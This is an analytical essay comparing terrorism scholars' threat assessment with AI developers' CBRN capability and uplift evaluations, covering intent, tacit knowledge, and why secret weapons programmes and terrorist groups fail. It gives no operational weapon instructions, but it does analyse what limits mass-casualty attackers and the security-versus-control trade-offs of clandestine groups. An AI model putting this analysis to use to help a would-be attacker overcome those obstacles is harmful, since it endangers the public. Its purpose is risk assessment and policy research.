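# Terrorist groups, AI capability tests and the risk of mass-casualty attacks

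## What do terrorism scholars and AI evaluators each measure?

Terrorism analysts and AI evaluators both try to estimate how likely a mass-casualty attack is, meaning an attack that kills or injures very many people. A terrorism analyst usually studies a particular group, and asks whether its leaders would want such an attack and could organise one without the police or an intelligence service finding out. This is called actor-centric assessment, which estimates a threat from the intentions, resources, organisation and behaviour of those who might carry it out. An evaluator at an AI company studies a particular model, and asks whether it could help somebody make or use a weapon that kills on that scale. The evaluator runs capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, or help a person do, in a dangerous field. AI companies now rely on such tests when they decide whether to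 release a model and with what safeguards, so it matters how closely a test result tracks the chance of an attack.

### Intent, capability and opportunity

Analysts commonly divide a threat into three parts. Intent is the wish to carry out an attack and the decision to try. Capability is the means to do it. Opportunity is a way of reaching a target before anyone intervenes. *Terrorism Net Assessment* (Kelly, Gompert and Sudkamp, 2023), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applies this framework to foreign jihadist groups. It uses the term "access" for opportunity and takes the framework from a 2004 RAND study by Kim Cragin and Sara Daly.

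For Kelly and colleagues, intent covers two separate decisions: that an attack on some target is desirable, and that the group will now attempt it. Leaders make the second decision by weighing risk and the odds of success, as any organisation would. Capability covers what keeps the group going (ideology, leadership, recruitment, publicity) and what a specific operation needs, such as money, training, technical specialists, a safe place to work and operational security (measures to avoid detection). Opportunity requires a target with a weakness and the group's belief that it can exploit that weakness at a tolerable risk. Kelly and colleagues present this as a preliminary think piece and did not apply the method to any real group, so it is useful for its definitions but offers no findings about which groups are dangerous.

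As early as 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer, writing about rival states, defined perceived threat as estimated capability times estimated intent. Analysts multiply the two because a threat requires both. France has nuclear weapons, but neighboring Belgians don't feel threatened because France has almost no intent to attack them. Multiplying gives a threat close to zero, whereas adding would rate France as a threat on capability alone.

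Written as probabilities, for one group over one year, the rule is:

P(attack succeeds) = P(group tries) × P(group is able, if it tries) × P(nobody stops it, if it tries and is able)

Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of trying, a 2% chance of being able to build and use the weapon if it tries, and a 50% chance of getting through if it has the weapon. Its yearly chance of success is 0.5%, or one in 200. Cut the chance of trying to one in a thousand and the result falls to one in 100,000, whatever the group's scientists are like. A term near zero keeps the whole small. (It does not keep the whole from growing, though. A tenfold rise in ability still multiplies that tiny figure by ten.)

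The "if" clauses are there because the parts are not independent. People may try what they think they can do. Kelly and colleagues argue that when terrorists believe American preparations make an attack extremely risky, their intent weakens and the threat falls. Believing that an attack has become easier should likewise strengthen their intent. If an AI model doubled the group's ability from 2% to 4% and nothing else changed, the yearly chance would go from one in 200 to one in 100. If the leaders also noticed, and their chance of trying rose from 50% to 80%, it would be about one in 60. A group that overrates its AI model may also start a project it would otherwise have left alone, and then fail.

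Threat is only part of risk. IEEE's *Threat Assessment* describes a common formula that multiplies the likelihood of a threat by the target's vulnerability and by the consequence of a successful attack. People worry about attacks this improbable because of the consequences if one succeeds.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The capability an attacker needs depends on the weapon. The debate over AI and terrorism mostly concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats them as broad classes of threat that could harm a large number of people, but the four have rather little else in common.

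A nuclear weapon releases energy through an explosive chain reaction, and one could destroy the centre of a city. It is also the hardest weapon for a terrorist group to acquire, because it requires materials that states produce and guard. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It is much easier to make, but it would probably kill few people quickly, and most of the damage would come from contamination, fear and cleanup costs.

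Chemical weapons poison people, but the harm does not spread from victim to victim as an infection does, so the toll depends on how much of the chemical the attackers have and how many people they expose to it. The best-known terrorist case is the 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, which injured many more people than it killed. Biological weapons use microbes, or toxins that living things produce, and have the widest range of possible effects, from poisoning a handful of people to, in principle, starting a contagious disease that travels far beyond the place of release. Attacks toward the contagious end of that range are much harder to carry out, and there is no evidence that any terrorist group has caused mass casualties with a contagious agent. Contagion may also deter a movement that fights on behalf of some population, because it would have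 to accept infecting that population, but it would not deter a sect that wants the world to end.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that their descriptions of possible attackers mostly concern chemical and biological threats, with less coverage of radiological and nuclear ones. There is also no standard threshold for "mass casualties". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets it at 100 or more, which is far above the toll of most terrorist attacks but very small compared with that of an epidemic.

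### Three meanings of "capability"

Terrorism scholars and AI evaluators both use the word "capability", but it can refer to what a model can do, what a person can do with the model, or what a group can carry out in secret. Treating these as one quantity causes a good deal of confusion.

Automated tests measure what a model can do. The model answers multiple-choice or open questions, or works through a task of several steps, and a program marks the result. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about laboratory problems. These tests are cheap to repeat and cover many subjects, but as Zhang notes, they do not imitate the back-and-forth of a real attempt at misuse well. Evaluators therefore add expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and test how much help they can get from the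 model. The outcome depends partly on who the specialists are and what resources they have.

Finding out what a person can do with a model takes an uplift study. Uplift is the improvement in performance that comes from using an AI model instead of the tools people already had. The design comes from medical trials: one set of participants gets the model, a comparison set does not, and the researchers measure the difference. In a trial that researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley published in March 2026, and that Zhang describes, the participants were novices, people without specialist training in the field, and the comparison set had ordinary internet search. (Those with the models were about four times as accurate on questions of biosecurity knowledge.)

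The result of an uplift study depends largely on what the model is compared with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* defines "material uplift" as the gain over what other public tools and literature already make possible, so the same model can show more uplift against a weak baseline than against a strong one. The choice of outcome matters as much. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts a 2024 RAND study, which found no statistically significant improvement in the planning of biological attacks, with a December 2025 RAND paper, which concluded that current models do raise the risk of biological weapons. The researchers used different methods and measured different outcomes, so the results may neither contradict each other nor reflect a change in the models between the two dates.

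What a terrorist group can carry out in secret is even further from what these tests measure. A trial participant is given a task, a place to work and a time limit, and need not fear arrest. A terrorist group has to choose its own task, find people it can trust, pay for everything, notice its own mistakes and keep the work secret, possibly for years. Terrorism scholars call the ability to do this organisational capacity. The group also needs tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and from one another and that is hard to write down. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes among its criteria how often users would succeed in producing and deploying a weapon, but nobody can lawfully run that experiment. Evaluators therefore measure stand-ins, and someone has to judge how far success on those would carry over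 to a real weapon.

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. A threshold is a level of capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict the model. Zhang describes these policies as nested if-then commitments. Crossing a lower threshold might limit access to verified users, and crossing a high one might mean no public release. Microsoft's "critical" threshold for CBRN weapons, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), applies when a model would really help an expert to create a new kind of weapon, or would make it much easier for someone with little skill to build and use an existing kind. This threshold goes a step beyond test questions because it covers what people can do with a model. It doesn't account for how many low-skilled people would want to try, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety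 Frameworks* scores the policy zero on stating its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers.

### The challenge to capability scores, and the reply

A capability score covers only one of several factors in the risk of an attack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, for example, begins its pathway for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm with a human attacker described as intentional and competent, whom the AI model makes more effective. That is a reasonable way to map a danger, but it assumes the intent and competence that a terrorism analyst is trying to estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, starts from the same problem, that a worrying test result does not by itself show how much the overall risk of a bioterrorist attack has risen.

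Zhang proposes that evaluators specify a threat actor, the person or group that might carry out an attack, before they run the test. The profile would cover six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. This would make results much easier to compare. However, all six attributes describe the actor's means, so even a complete profile would not cover intent.

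According to the strong form of the challenge, a test score without an actor has almost no bearing on the likelihood of an attack. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told a committee of Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Someone who accepts the strong challenge would dispute even that tests can show danger. If every group that wanted to kill thousands would collapse over recruitment, money or secrecy well before its members needed an expert's answer, a model with perfect marks in virology would not make an attack more likely. The argument is valid, but it depends on the factual premise that better answers seldom lead to better-run plots, which may be true of only some actors.

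The claim that capability has been the binding limit all along runs against both forms. Probably the most widely read version is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. He worries that a lack of rare technical skill has kept people who would like to cause a catastrophe from doing so, and that AI models may supply that skill. Not all terrorism scholars reject this. Kelly and colleagues write that the most catastrophic attacks require considerable capabilities, but add that this could change, citing biological attacks as an example.

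The formula gives "binding" a fairly exact meaning: the binding factor is the one that could raise the danger most if it increased. The group in the invented case above had an even chance of trying and an even chance of getting through, so raising either to certainty would double the danger. Raising its ability from 2% to 100% would multiply the danger by fifty. Capability is therefore the limit for that group, while for a team of virologists with no wish to attack anyone, the limit is intent. The total danger is a sum over everybody who might try, so it depends heavily on whether the people whose ability a model raises most are also people who would make a sustained attempt.

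Amodei says the best objection to his own worry is the gap between how useful a model is in principle and how likely bad actors are to use it, since the unskilled people who stand to gain the most are often disturbed and unpredictable. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) grants that people who seriously attempt such attacks are rare and mostly bad at it, but he is not much reassured. He argues that the harm follows a power law, meaning that a very few events account for most of the damage, so the first competent attempt could be a catastrophe. His argument concerns the severity of an attack and doesn't change the estimate of its likelihood.

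The two positions imply different historical records. If lack of skill is what has held attackers back, a fair number of people should have wanted mass casualties, worked hard to cause them, and failed at a technical obstacle that a knowledgeable adviser could have removed. If the strong challenge is right, such people should be scarce, or there should be groups that had trained scientists and failed anyway. A group can fail for both reasons, and judging which mattered then requires a close look at who knew what and who was willing to tell the leader.

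## How many violent groups and individuals want mass casualties?

No one has a reliable count, but most terrorism scholars think only a small minority of violent groups and individuals want to cause mass casualties. In *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014) set out to identify who might attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons. They assumed from the start that only a small subset of the violent actors hostile to the country would ever try to do so. The reasoning behind this assumption is about fifty years old and concerns what terrorists need from other people.

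### Why most terrorists limit their own violence

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at RAND, told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2008). He had nuclear terrorism in mind. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, Jenkins (1975) argued that anything nuclear would attract terrorists mainly because of the fear and publicity it would generate, and a hoax might generate both. The best-known groups of the time fitted his description. The journalist Judith Miller recalls in *Catastrophe Update* that the IRA in Northern Ireland, ETA in Spain, the Red Brigades in Italy and the Red Army Faction in Germany had not killed in large numbers.

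Jenkins, in *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006), later listed what had held such groups back. Terrorists had a sense of morality and a self-image to maintain. They also wanted to keep the group together, to avoid public outrage that leads to a crackdown, and to avoid alienating the people they claimed to fight for. A separatist movement relies on those people for recruits, money and hiding places, and a massacre puts all of that at risk. It may also put the political goal out of reach, because a government that might negotiate with bombers would find it very hard to negotiate with people who had poisoned a city. In a report that the Los Angeles Times (1985) covered, Jenkins had already argued that killing large numbers of people with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would not serve the purposes of most terrorist groups, although he expected terrorism in general to become bloodier.

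Jihadists in Iraq later used chlorine in several vehicle bombings, which mostly failed as chemical attacks. According to Ackerman and colleagues, the bombings still had a tremendous psychological effect on the Iraqi public, which turned even more strongly against the jihadists.

Jenkins was right about the bloodshed. By his own account, the worst attacks of the 1970s killed tens of people, the worst of the 1980s killed hundreds, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 killed thousands. About twenty years after the Los Alamos speech, Bruce Hoffman, another RAND alumnus, challenged Jenkins's famous line. In Miller's summary, Hoffman argued that religious agendas were replacing nationalist and ideological ones and would bring slaughter on a new scale. In 2006 Jenkins revised the line, writing that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. He argued that long,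 brutal conflicts had worn away the old constraints, the more squeamish members had dropped out, and audiences used to terrorism paid attention only to higher body counts. He thought jihadists seemed ready to murder millions if necessary. This was an expert's judgement, and he did not estimate how many people it applied to.

But he did not think that restraint had disappeared. He wrote that some terrorists still operated below their capacity, and that even the most fanatical jihadists argued about how many Muslim deaths they could accept, whether Shiite Muslims were potential allies or apostates, and whether beheadings did their cause more harm than good. Operating below capacity is quite good evidence that the restraint is real, because a group that could kill more people with the weapons it already has, but doesn't, isn't held back by a lack of skill.

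### Who lacks these restraints

Most of these restraints depend on a group answering to somebody and wanting something that only living people can give. Apocalyptic belief can remove both conditions. A sect that expects the world to end and its own members to be saved has no settlement to protect and no wider public to win over. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo subway attack, is the standard example.

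Revenge is different because an avenger focuses on what the victims deserve and may care little about what killing them will achieve. In 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd issued a religious ruling that declared the use of weapons of mass destruction legitimate, partly as retaliation for Muslim deaths. This reasoning can justify killing more of the enemy, but it does less to justify deaths among the avenger's own people, so it favors weapons that affect only the target area over weapons that spread.

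In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out that even Islamic State has constituents and would not want large numbers of its supporters to fall ill. They worry more about cults and what the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", people whose crimes come mainly from a hatred of society and a desire to make it collapse. Many of these people want mass casualties and have no constituents to lose. The FBI's definition covers a wide range of criminal conduct, though, so counting the people who fit it would not show how many would attempt a mass-casualty attack.

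Lone actors, who plan and carry out an attack without a group's direction or help, have no comrades to object to mass casualties and no recruits to scare off. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) cites a study that classed 52.9% of lone actors in plots and attacks between 1990 and 2012 as socially isolated. But many lone actors kill for a movement's cause and presumably care what its followers will think. They also have no group to share the work of an attack.

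### Why a wish for many deaths seldom leads to a CBRN weapon

Jenkins kept the question of how many deaths terrorists want separate from the question of which weapon they will choose. Ten years after he revised his famous line he was still arguing, in Jenkins and Lauder (2016), in *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat*, that people overrate the danger of nuclear terrorism. (John Lauder, a former director of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, argued the opposite in the same paper.)

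Most groups that want a high death toll choose familiar methods. Byman and Subrahmanian report that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. They describe terrorist groups as conservative, short of money and under constant pressure. A new kind of bomb that fails to go off wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the group, and an operational mistake can expose a whole network. Testing an unfamiliar weapon also gives the authorities more chances to notice. Even the September 11 attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

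Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin reach a similar view in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point. As an example of terrorist ingenuity, they cite the Provisional IRA's use in its bombs of a cheap Swiss timer made to remind motorists that their parking was about to run out. They reduce two earlier checklists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists, with 19 features between them, to capability, availability and effect. As they acknowledge, nobody has tested either checklist against data, so the scheme can organise examples but cannot predict what a given group will pick. Jenkins offers some support from role-playing exercises. When analysts play terrorists and have to plan an operation themselves, he writes, some attacks begin to look less attractive or harder to plan, and the range of likely attacks narrows.

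Even a group that cared only about the number of dead would have reason to prefer reliable methods. Suppose it could carry out a bombing with a 50% chance of killing 60 people, or a biological attack with a 1% chance of killing 2,000. The bombing has 30 expected deaths and the biological attack has 20, so the group would choose the bombing. (This understates the advantage of bombing, because the group could carry out several bombings in the time a biological attack would take.) If an AI model raised the biological attack's chance of success from 1% to 2%, its expected deaths would rise to 40 and the group would choose it instead.

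A separatist movement with the same two options would also choose the bomb, but because it would regard 2,000 deaths as a disaster for its cause. A better chance of success would not make the biological attack more attractive to it. An outside observer sees two groups that use bombs and show no interest in biology, but only the other group would change its mind if the biological weapon became easier to make. Scholars often mention technological conservatism and strategic restraint together as reasons for calm, but conservatism is largely a judgement about what works, so it protects people only while the weapon remains unreliable.

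### Did COVID-19 make jihadists more interested in biological weapons?

The pandemic showed extremists how much damage a contagious disease can do. In RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (2022), John Parachini and Rohan Gunaratna examined the narratives that Islamic State and al-Qaeda put out about the disease. They found no causal relationship between the pandemic and the two groups' interest in biological weapons. RAND describes the prospect of either group pursuing such weapons as "not zero" but unlikely, because doing so is difficult and the groups have easier alternatives.

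Propaganda is weak evidence of what a group is doing in secret, and the study covered only jihadists. Some right-wing extremists did show an interest in spreading the virus deliberately. In *Going Viral* (CTC Sentinel, 2022), Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek looked more broadly and also concluded that the pandemic had probably changed little, and that its effect on any group would depend heavily on the group's ideology.

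These findings make it less likely that terrorists lacked interest in using disease as a weapon simply because they had not noticed how destructive it could be. They cannot show what would happen if such a weapon became easier to make, because the pandemic did not make it any easier. *Future Trajectories*, a chapter in *Terrorism and the Pandemic*, a book on how extremists responded to the disease, argues that masks and limits on gatherings even undermined plans to infect groups of people. It also warns that a more dangerous disease in future could revive the motivation for bioterrorism. If so, the wish to use disease as a weapon depends partly on the prospects of success.

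### The two-populations argument

The fact that few people want mass casualties is less comforting if a lack of skill is what stops them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, is closely associated with this argument. It holds that catastrophic attacks don't happen because almost nobody has both the skill to make a mass-casualty weapon and the wish to use it. A tool that gave the skill to people with the wish would therefore matter even if there were very few of them. Amodei's worry about AI models supplying rare technical skill has the same structure. The gap between wish and skill is not controversial. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also notes that desire and capability to use biological weapons "do not always coexist".

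Suppose that 1,000 people in the world would make a sustained attempt at a mass-casualty attack, and that one in 100,000 of them has the necessary skill. The expected number of capable attackers is then 0.01, or effectively none. If an AI model raised the share with the skill to one in 100, the expected number would rise to ten. This thousandfold increase would be the same however many people were willing to try, but the resulting danger would still depend on how many there were. With only ten such people, the same model would raise the expected number of capable attackers to just 0.1.

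Few people have both the expertise and the intent to carry out a biological attack, but some do. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, to an American biodefence scientist.

How much AI could raise the risk depends heavily on why so few people have both the skill and the desire to kill thousands. If both traits are rare and it is mostly chance that few people have both, then supplying the skill would give would-be attackers what they lack. But long scientific training takes patience and tends to leave people with careers and colleagues they would not want to lose, so those who complete it may be especially unlikely to want mass casualties. Those who do want them may also be unusually bad at seeing any project through, in which case a model that answers technical questions would supply only part of what they lack.

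Klempner thinks that an AI model can help with persistence too. He holds that a lack of capability has historically constrained mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has, since wanting to cause mass harm takes no special knowledge. He also proposes that each time the effort a plot requires doubles, roughly half of the would-be attackers drop out. If 1,000 people would put in one month of work, about 60 would put in sixteen months. If a model cut the job from sixteen months to four, 250 people would do the work, about four times as many. Under this rule, making the task easier would increase the number of serious attackers as well as their skill.

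This idea is useful, but Klempner gives no source for the rule and no evidence that the drop-out rate is a half rather than, say, nine-tenths. His historical evidence is mainly Aum Shinrikyo, which failed frequently despite having money and motivation, and one sect cannot show what has limited extremists in general. Klempner also works for Alice, an AI safety company with a commercial interest in the danger he describes, which is a reason to want better evidence but doesn't make him wrong.

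### Preference, or a weapon out of reach?

Byman and Subrahmanian write that most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in true mass-casualty biological terrorism because large biological attacks are difficult to carry out, unpredictable in their strategic effects and potentially counterproductive. AI could make such attacks easier and perhaps somewhat more predictable, but it would not stop a group's own supporters from turning against it over an attack.

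The evidence that violent groups choose to limit casualties, rather than lack the means to cause more, is strongest for groups with a constituency. They hold back even with guns and bombs, which they know how to use, and jihadists in Iraq lost public support when they attacked with chlorine. There is no similar evidence for people without a constituency, so the reasons separatists hold back may not apply to nihilists.

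For some actors, difficulty explains the record better. Glazzard and colleagues, who are sceptical of alarm about AI, say that difficulties in making and deploying chemical, biological and radiological weapons largely explain why terrorists have used them so rarely. That is a more awkward explanation for sceptics than strategic restraint would be, because it holds only for as long as the difficulties do. (They do expect that attackers will still need a great deal of skill and knowledge.)

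Al-Qaeda is the clearest case of a group whose desire for mass-casualty weapons exceeded its ability to acquire them. Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a "religious duty", and Ackerman and colleagues cite more than 50 reports of al-Qaeda attempts to obtain, produce or use chemical and biological weapons. In 2006 Abu Hamza al-Muhajir, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, publicly called for qualified scientists to join the jihad. Evidently he already wanted such weapons and believed he lacked the skill to make them. Al-Qaeda had not always wanted them. In a 1999 memo Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of its leaders, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simply they could be made.

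Zawahiri's memo suggests that a group can come to want a weapon because it believes it can make one, whether or not that belief is true. One of al-Qaeda's online magazines later suggested that a weapon could be made in a home kitchen. War on the Rocks rejects this for biological weapons and notes that even state-sponsored programmes often needed years of testing. An AI model that gives confident, fluent answers could also lead groups to believe they can make a weapon, and their intent could then rise before their real capability does.

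Strategic restraint therefore seems a good explanation for most organised groups but a poor one for al-Qaeda's leaders, apocalyptic sects and people who simply hate humanity. The size of this second set is much harder to establish. According to CTC Sentinel, only 38 of more than 200,000 terrorist events recorded between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons, but that count excludes anyone who did not try only because such weapons seemed out of reach.

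## Why do secret weapons programmes fail even when their members have technical knowledge?

A group that wants mass casualties and has recruited scientists still has to build a working weapon. In *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, Zanders (1999) complained that other analysts virtually took it for granted that any group interested in these weapons would acquire and use them. He thought terrorists could succeed, but only by overcoming "enormous obstacles". Researchers who study laboratories and organisations have since identified several of these obstacles. Most of their evidence concerns biological weapons, where the first obstacle is that one scientist can learn little from another's written account.

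### What written instructions leave out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who did two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan on the former Soviet biological weapons programme, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that a programme can have all the information and expertise it needs and still fail. Part of her explanation is tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill, which she divides into two kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins. People could put the first kind into words, but they usually have to work side by side before anyone notices that it needs saying. The second kind depends on unconscious habit or is too complicated to describe, and a newcomer acquires it only by working with experts for a long time.

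One of her examples is an influenza experiment that alarmed American officials in 2011, partly because they feared that terrorists could repeat it after reading the published article. Philip Egert describes it in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, which contains reviews of her later book and her reply. The article was eight pages long. A large team working in one place had spent ten years preparing the experiment and another four carrying it out. Someone repeating it would probably need less time, if only because they would know it could be done, but eight pages cannot have held most of what the team had learned.

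Tacit knowledge can also disappear. In the early 2000s the US government struggled to remake a foam for its Trident missile warheads because many of the specialists had retired.

Kathleen Vogel, who has worked closely with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, emphasises that laboratory skill depends on particular places and people. She criticises analysts who count the technical ingredients of a weapon but ignore the social setting in which people use them. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, argues that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to make biological weapons without the accumulated experience of people who have worked on them. Both superpowers suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved weapons work from one site or team to another, even though they had the documents and could pay for the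 equipment.

Vogel's article *Bioweapons proliferation* acknowledges that existing accounts of tacit knowledge are too loose to show how serious a particular threat is or what policy would reduce it. Anyone can explain a failed programme afterwards by saying that it lacked tacit knowledge. To predict a failure, an analyst would have to name the skill that a group lacks and estimate how long its members would need to learn it.

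Terrorists have the same difficulty with much simpler weapons. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney says a bomber needs both techne, the technique that a manual can teach, and metis, the practical know-how that comes from doing the work. He argues that would-be terrorists can get plenty of techne but little metis from online manuals, so they still benefit from training camps and experienced instructors. If he is right about bombs, which many people know how to make, a lack of metis should be a bigger problem for weapons that hardly anyone has made.

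### Teamwork, continuity and management

Skilled people also need an organisation that lets them use their skill. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), the book that followed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article of the same name, compares the biological weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the sect Aum Shinrikyo. She looks at three internal factors (how a programme organised its work, how its managers behaved and the social setting of its science) and five external ones (foreign help, the ability to absorb that help, the leadership's priorities, money and location). She counts a programme as successful if it produced a weapon that could cause mass casualties, rather than one that could only contaminate a small area. Only the United States and the Soviet Union built one, and she thinks both got remarkably little for their investment.

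The American biological weapons programme lasted almost three decades and built a complete system for research, production and testing, but it never produced a weapon that suited the armed forces. Its managers coordinated it badly and reorganised it repeatedly, and political leaders gave it a low priority. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, kept political leaders informed of what the scientists could and could not do, and this helped to keep the project's funding stable. Nobody did this for the biological programme, so its projects kept stopping and starting.

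The Soviet programme had far more money and staff, but the KGB, the Communist Party and the official trade unions had representatives in every facility who interfered in scientific decisions. The sites were far apart, and advances at one often failed to reach the others. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the programme had achieved about as much as the American one by the 1960s, despite a twenty-year head start. It continued illegally for two decades after the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents.

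Secrecy makes teamwork, continuity and management worse. Scientists solve problems by talking to colleagues, but a secret programme has to limit who talks to whom. It may also have to move to avoid discovery, as Aum did when it left Tokyo for Mount Fuji and lost know-how. Its leaders tend to choose people they trust over people who are good at the work. Iraq's programme began with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime soon replaced them with Ba'ath Party loyalists.

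Jacques Hymans, who studies nuclear weapons programmes, reviewed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book for Eden and colleagues. He admires it but is puzzled that the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was the opposite of what science needs. He suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation may have helped, because scientists could escape Moscow's attention, while those in Iraq's small programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Soviet scientists were far from free. She adds that Wouter Basson, the director of South Africa's programme, had complete freedom from political and military control and used it to enrich himself. Her reply shows that freedom alone is not enough, but it does not show which of her factors mattered most. With eight factors and only five programmes, several explanations will fit the evidence equally well.

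Hymans also questions the standard of success. An army wants a weapon that it can aim, that works quickly and that spares its own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people needs none of this. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet the Soviets struggled for years afterwards to produce battlefield weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the leak was an accident and that an agent is not yet a weapon. That is fair as a definition, but terrorists don't have to meet military requirements. The record of state programmes therefore probably overstates the difficulty for terrorists in this respect, but understates it in another, because they don't have a Soviet production plant.

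Smaller state programmes are a closer comparison for terrorist groups. Cross and Carus write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that most had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed effective weapons, even though their governments protected them. But they also argue that governments saw little military use in biological weapons. Some of these programmes may have produced so little because people in power didn't much care whether they succeeded.

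### Why control costs secrecy

The leaders of a terrorist group must communicate with members to direct them, and every message may help the police. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Jacob Shapiro asks whether the tools leaders use to monitor and discipline members also create weaknesses that governments can exploit. A Modern War Institute podcast episode with Shapiro, also called *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, describes the dilemma as a trade-off between security and command.

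There is quite good evidence that leaders of terrorist groups give up security for control. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) begins with a letter from the late 1990s in which al-Qaeda's military commander scolded an explosives expert over his travel expenses. The expert had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest. Shapiro and Siegel then read 90 memoirs by former members of terrorist groups, from nineteenth-century Russian Marxists to recent Islamists. Of these, 57 described significant problems in getting members to do what leaders wanted, 65 described at least three levels of authority, and 25 mentioned written records to monitor members that could have helped the authorities. The true share that kept such records is probably higher, because few people mention paperwork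 in their memoirs.

Written records can damage a secret group when police find them. In 1986 French police seized a large cache of documents from the Basque separatist group ETA at a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them in a series of raids. The following year the French caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

Shapiro and Siegel also examined 109 documents that coalition forces captured in 2007 from the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq. One memo told local leaders to send in all their information every week and keep none of it, because of the security risk. Yet the organisation kept listing its fighters and equipment, and over a few months the period covered by each financial report fell from two months to fifteen days. Its leaders worried that members who stole or killed too freely would turn the local population against them.

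A leader needs records partly because failure is weak evidence of who is to blame. In an invented example, an honest and competent team fails at a difficult step 70% of the time, and a lazy or dishonest team fails 90% of the time. A leader who starts out thinking both kinds of team equally likely should still put the chance that the team is honest and competent at 44% after one failure, and at 22% after five straight failures. A leader with no record of the earlier attempts would know even less.

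Terrorist leaders can't replace people they doubt as easily as managers in an ordinary business can. Shapiro and Siegel model the effects of this mathematically. In their model, a boss repeatedly chooses between a better and a worse middleman, either of whom may keep some of the money meant for an attack. A boss with endless replacements would drop anyone who failed, but a boss with only these two may do better by punishing the better one, using the worse one for a while and then switching back. The punishment works only if both sides can remember what happened. Since leaders may die or go to prison at any time, the group has a reason to keep written records.

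None of this paperwork concerned a CBRN programme, and the Iraqi group remained very violent while producing it. A group can evidently manage the burden of control when it uses familiar weapons. That burden would probably be harder to manage in a CBRN programme, because the work lasts longer and leaders have more trouble judging whether it is going well.

The size of the group poses a similar problem. Suppose a project needs one crucial skill. All the numbers that follow are invented. Each member has an independent 20% chance of having the skill, and also an independent 10% chance of exposing the group before it finishes, whether through an arrest, a careless message or a change of heart. For a group of *n* people:

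P(skilled and unexposed) = (1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 0.9ⁿ

| Members | Somebody has the skill | Nobody exposes the group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 49% | 73% | 36% |
| 5 | 67% | 59% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 35% | 31% |
| 20 | 99% | 12% | 12% |

The first few recruits help because the group needs their skill. After the fifth, each new member adds more risk of exposure than skill. A group of 20 almost certainly has the skill it needs, but it is so likely to be discovered before it finishes that one person working alone would have a better chance of success.

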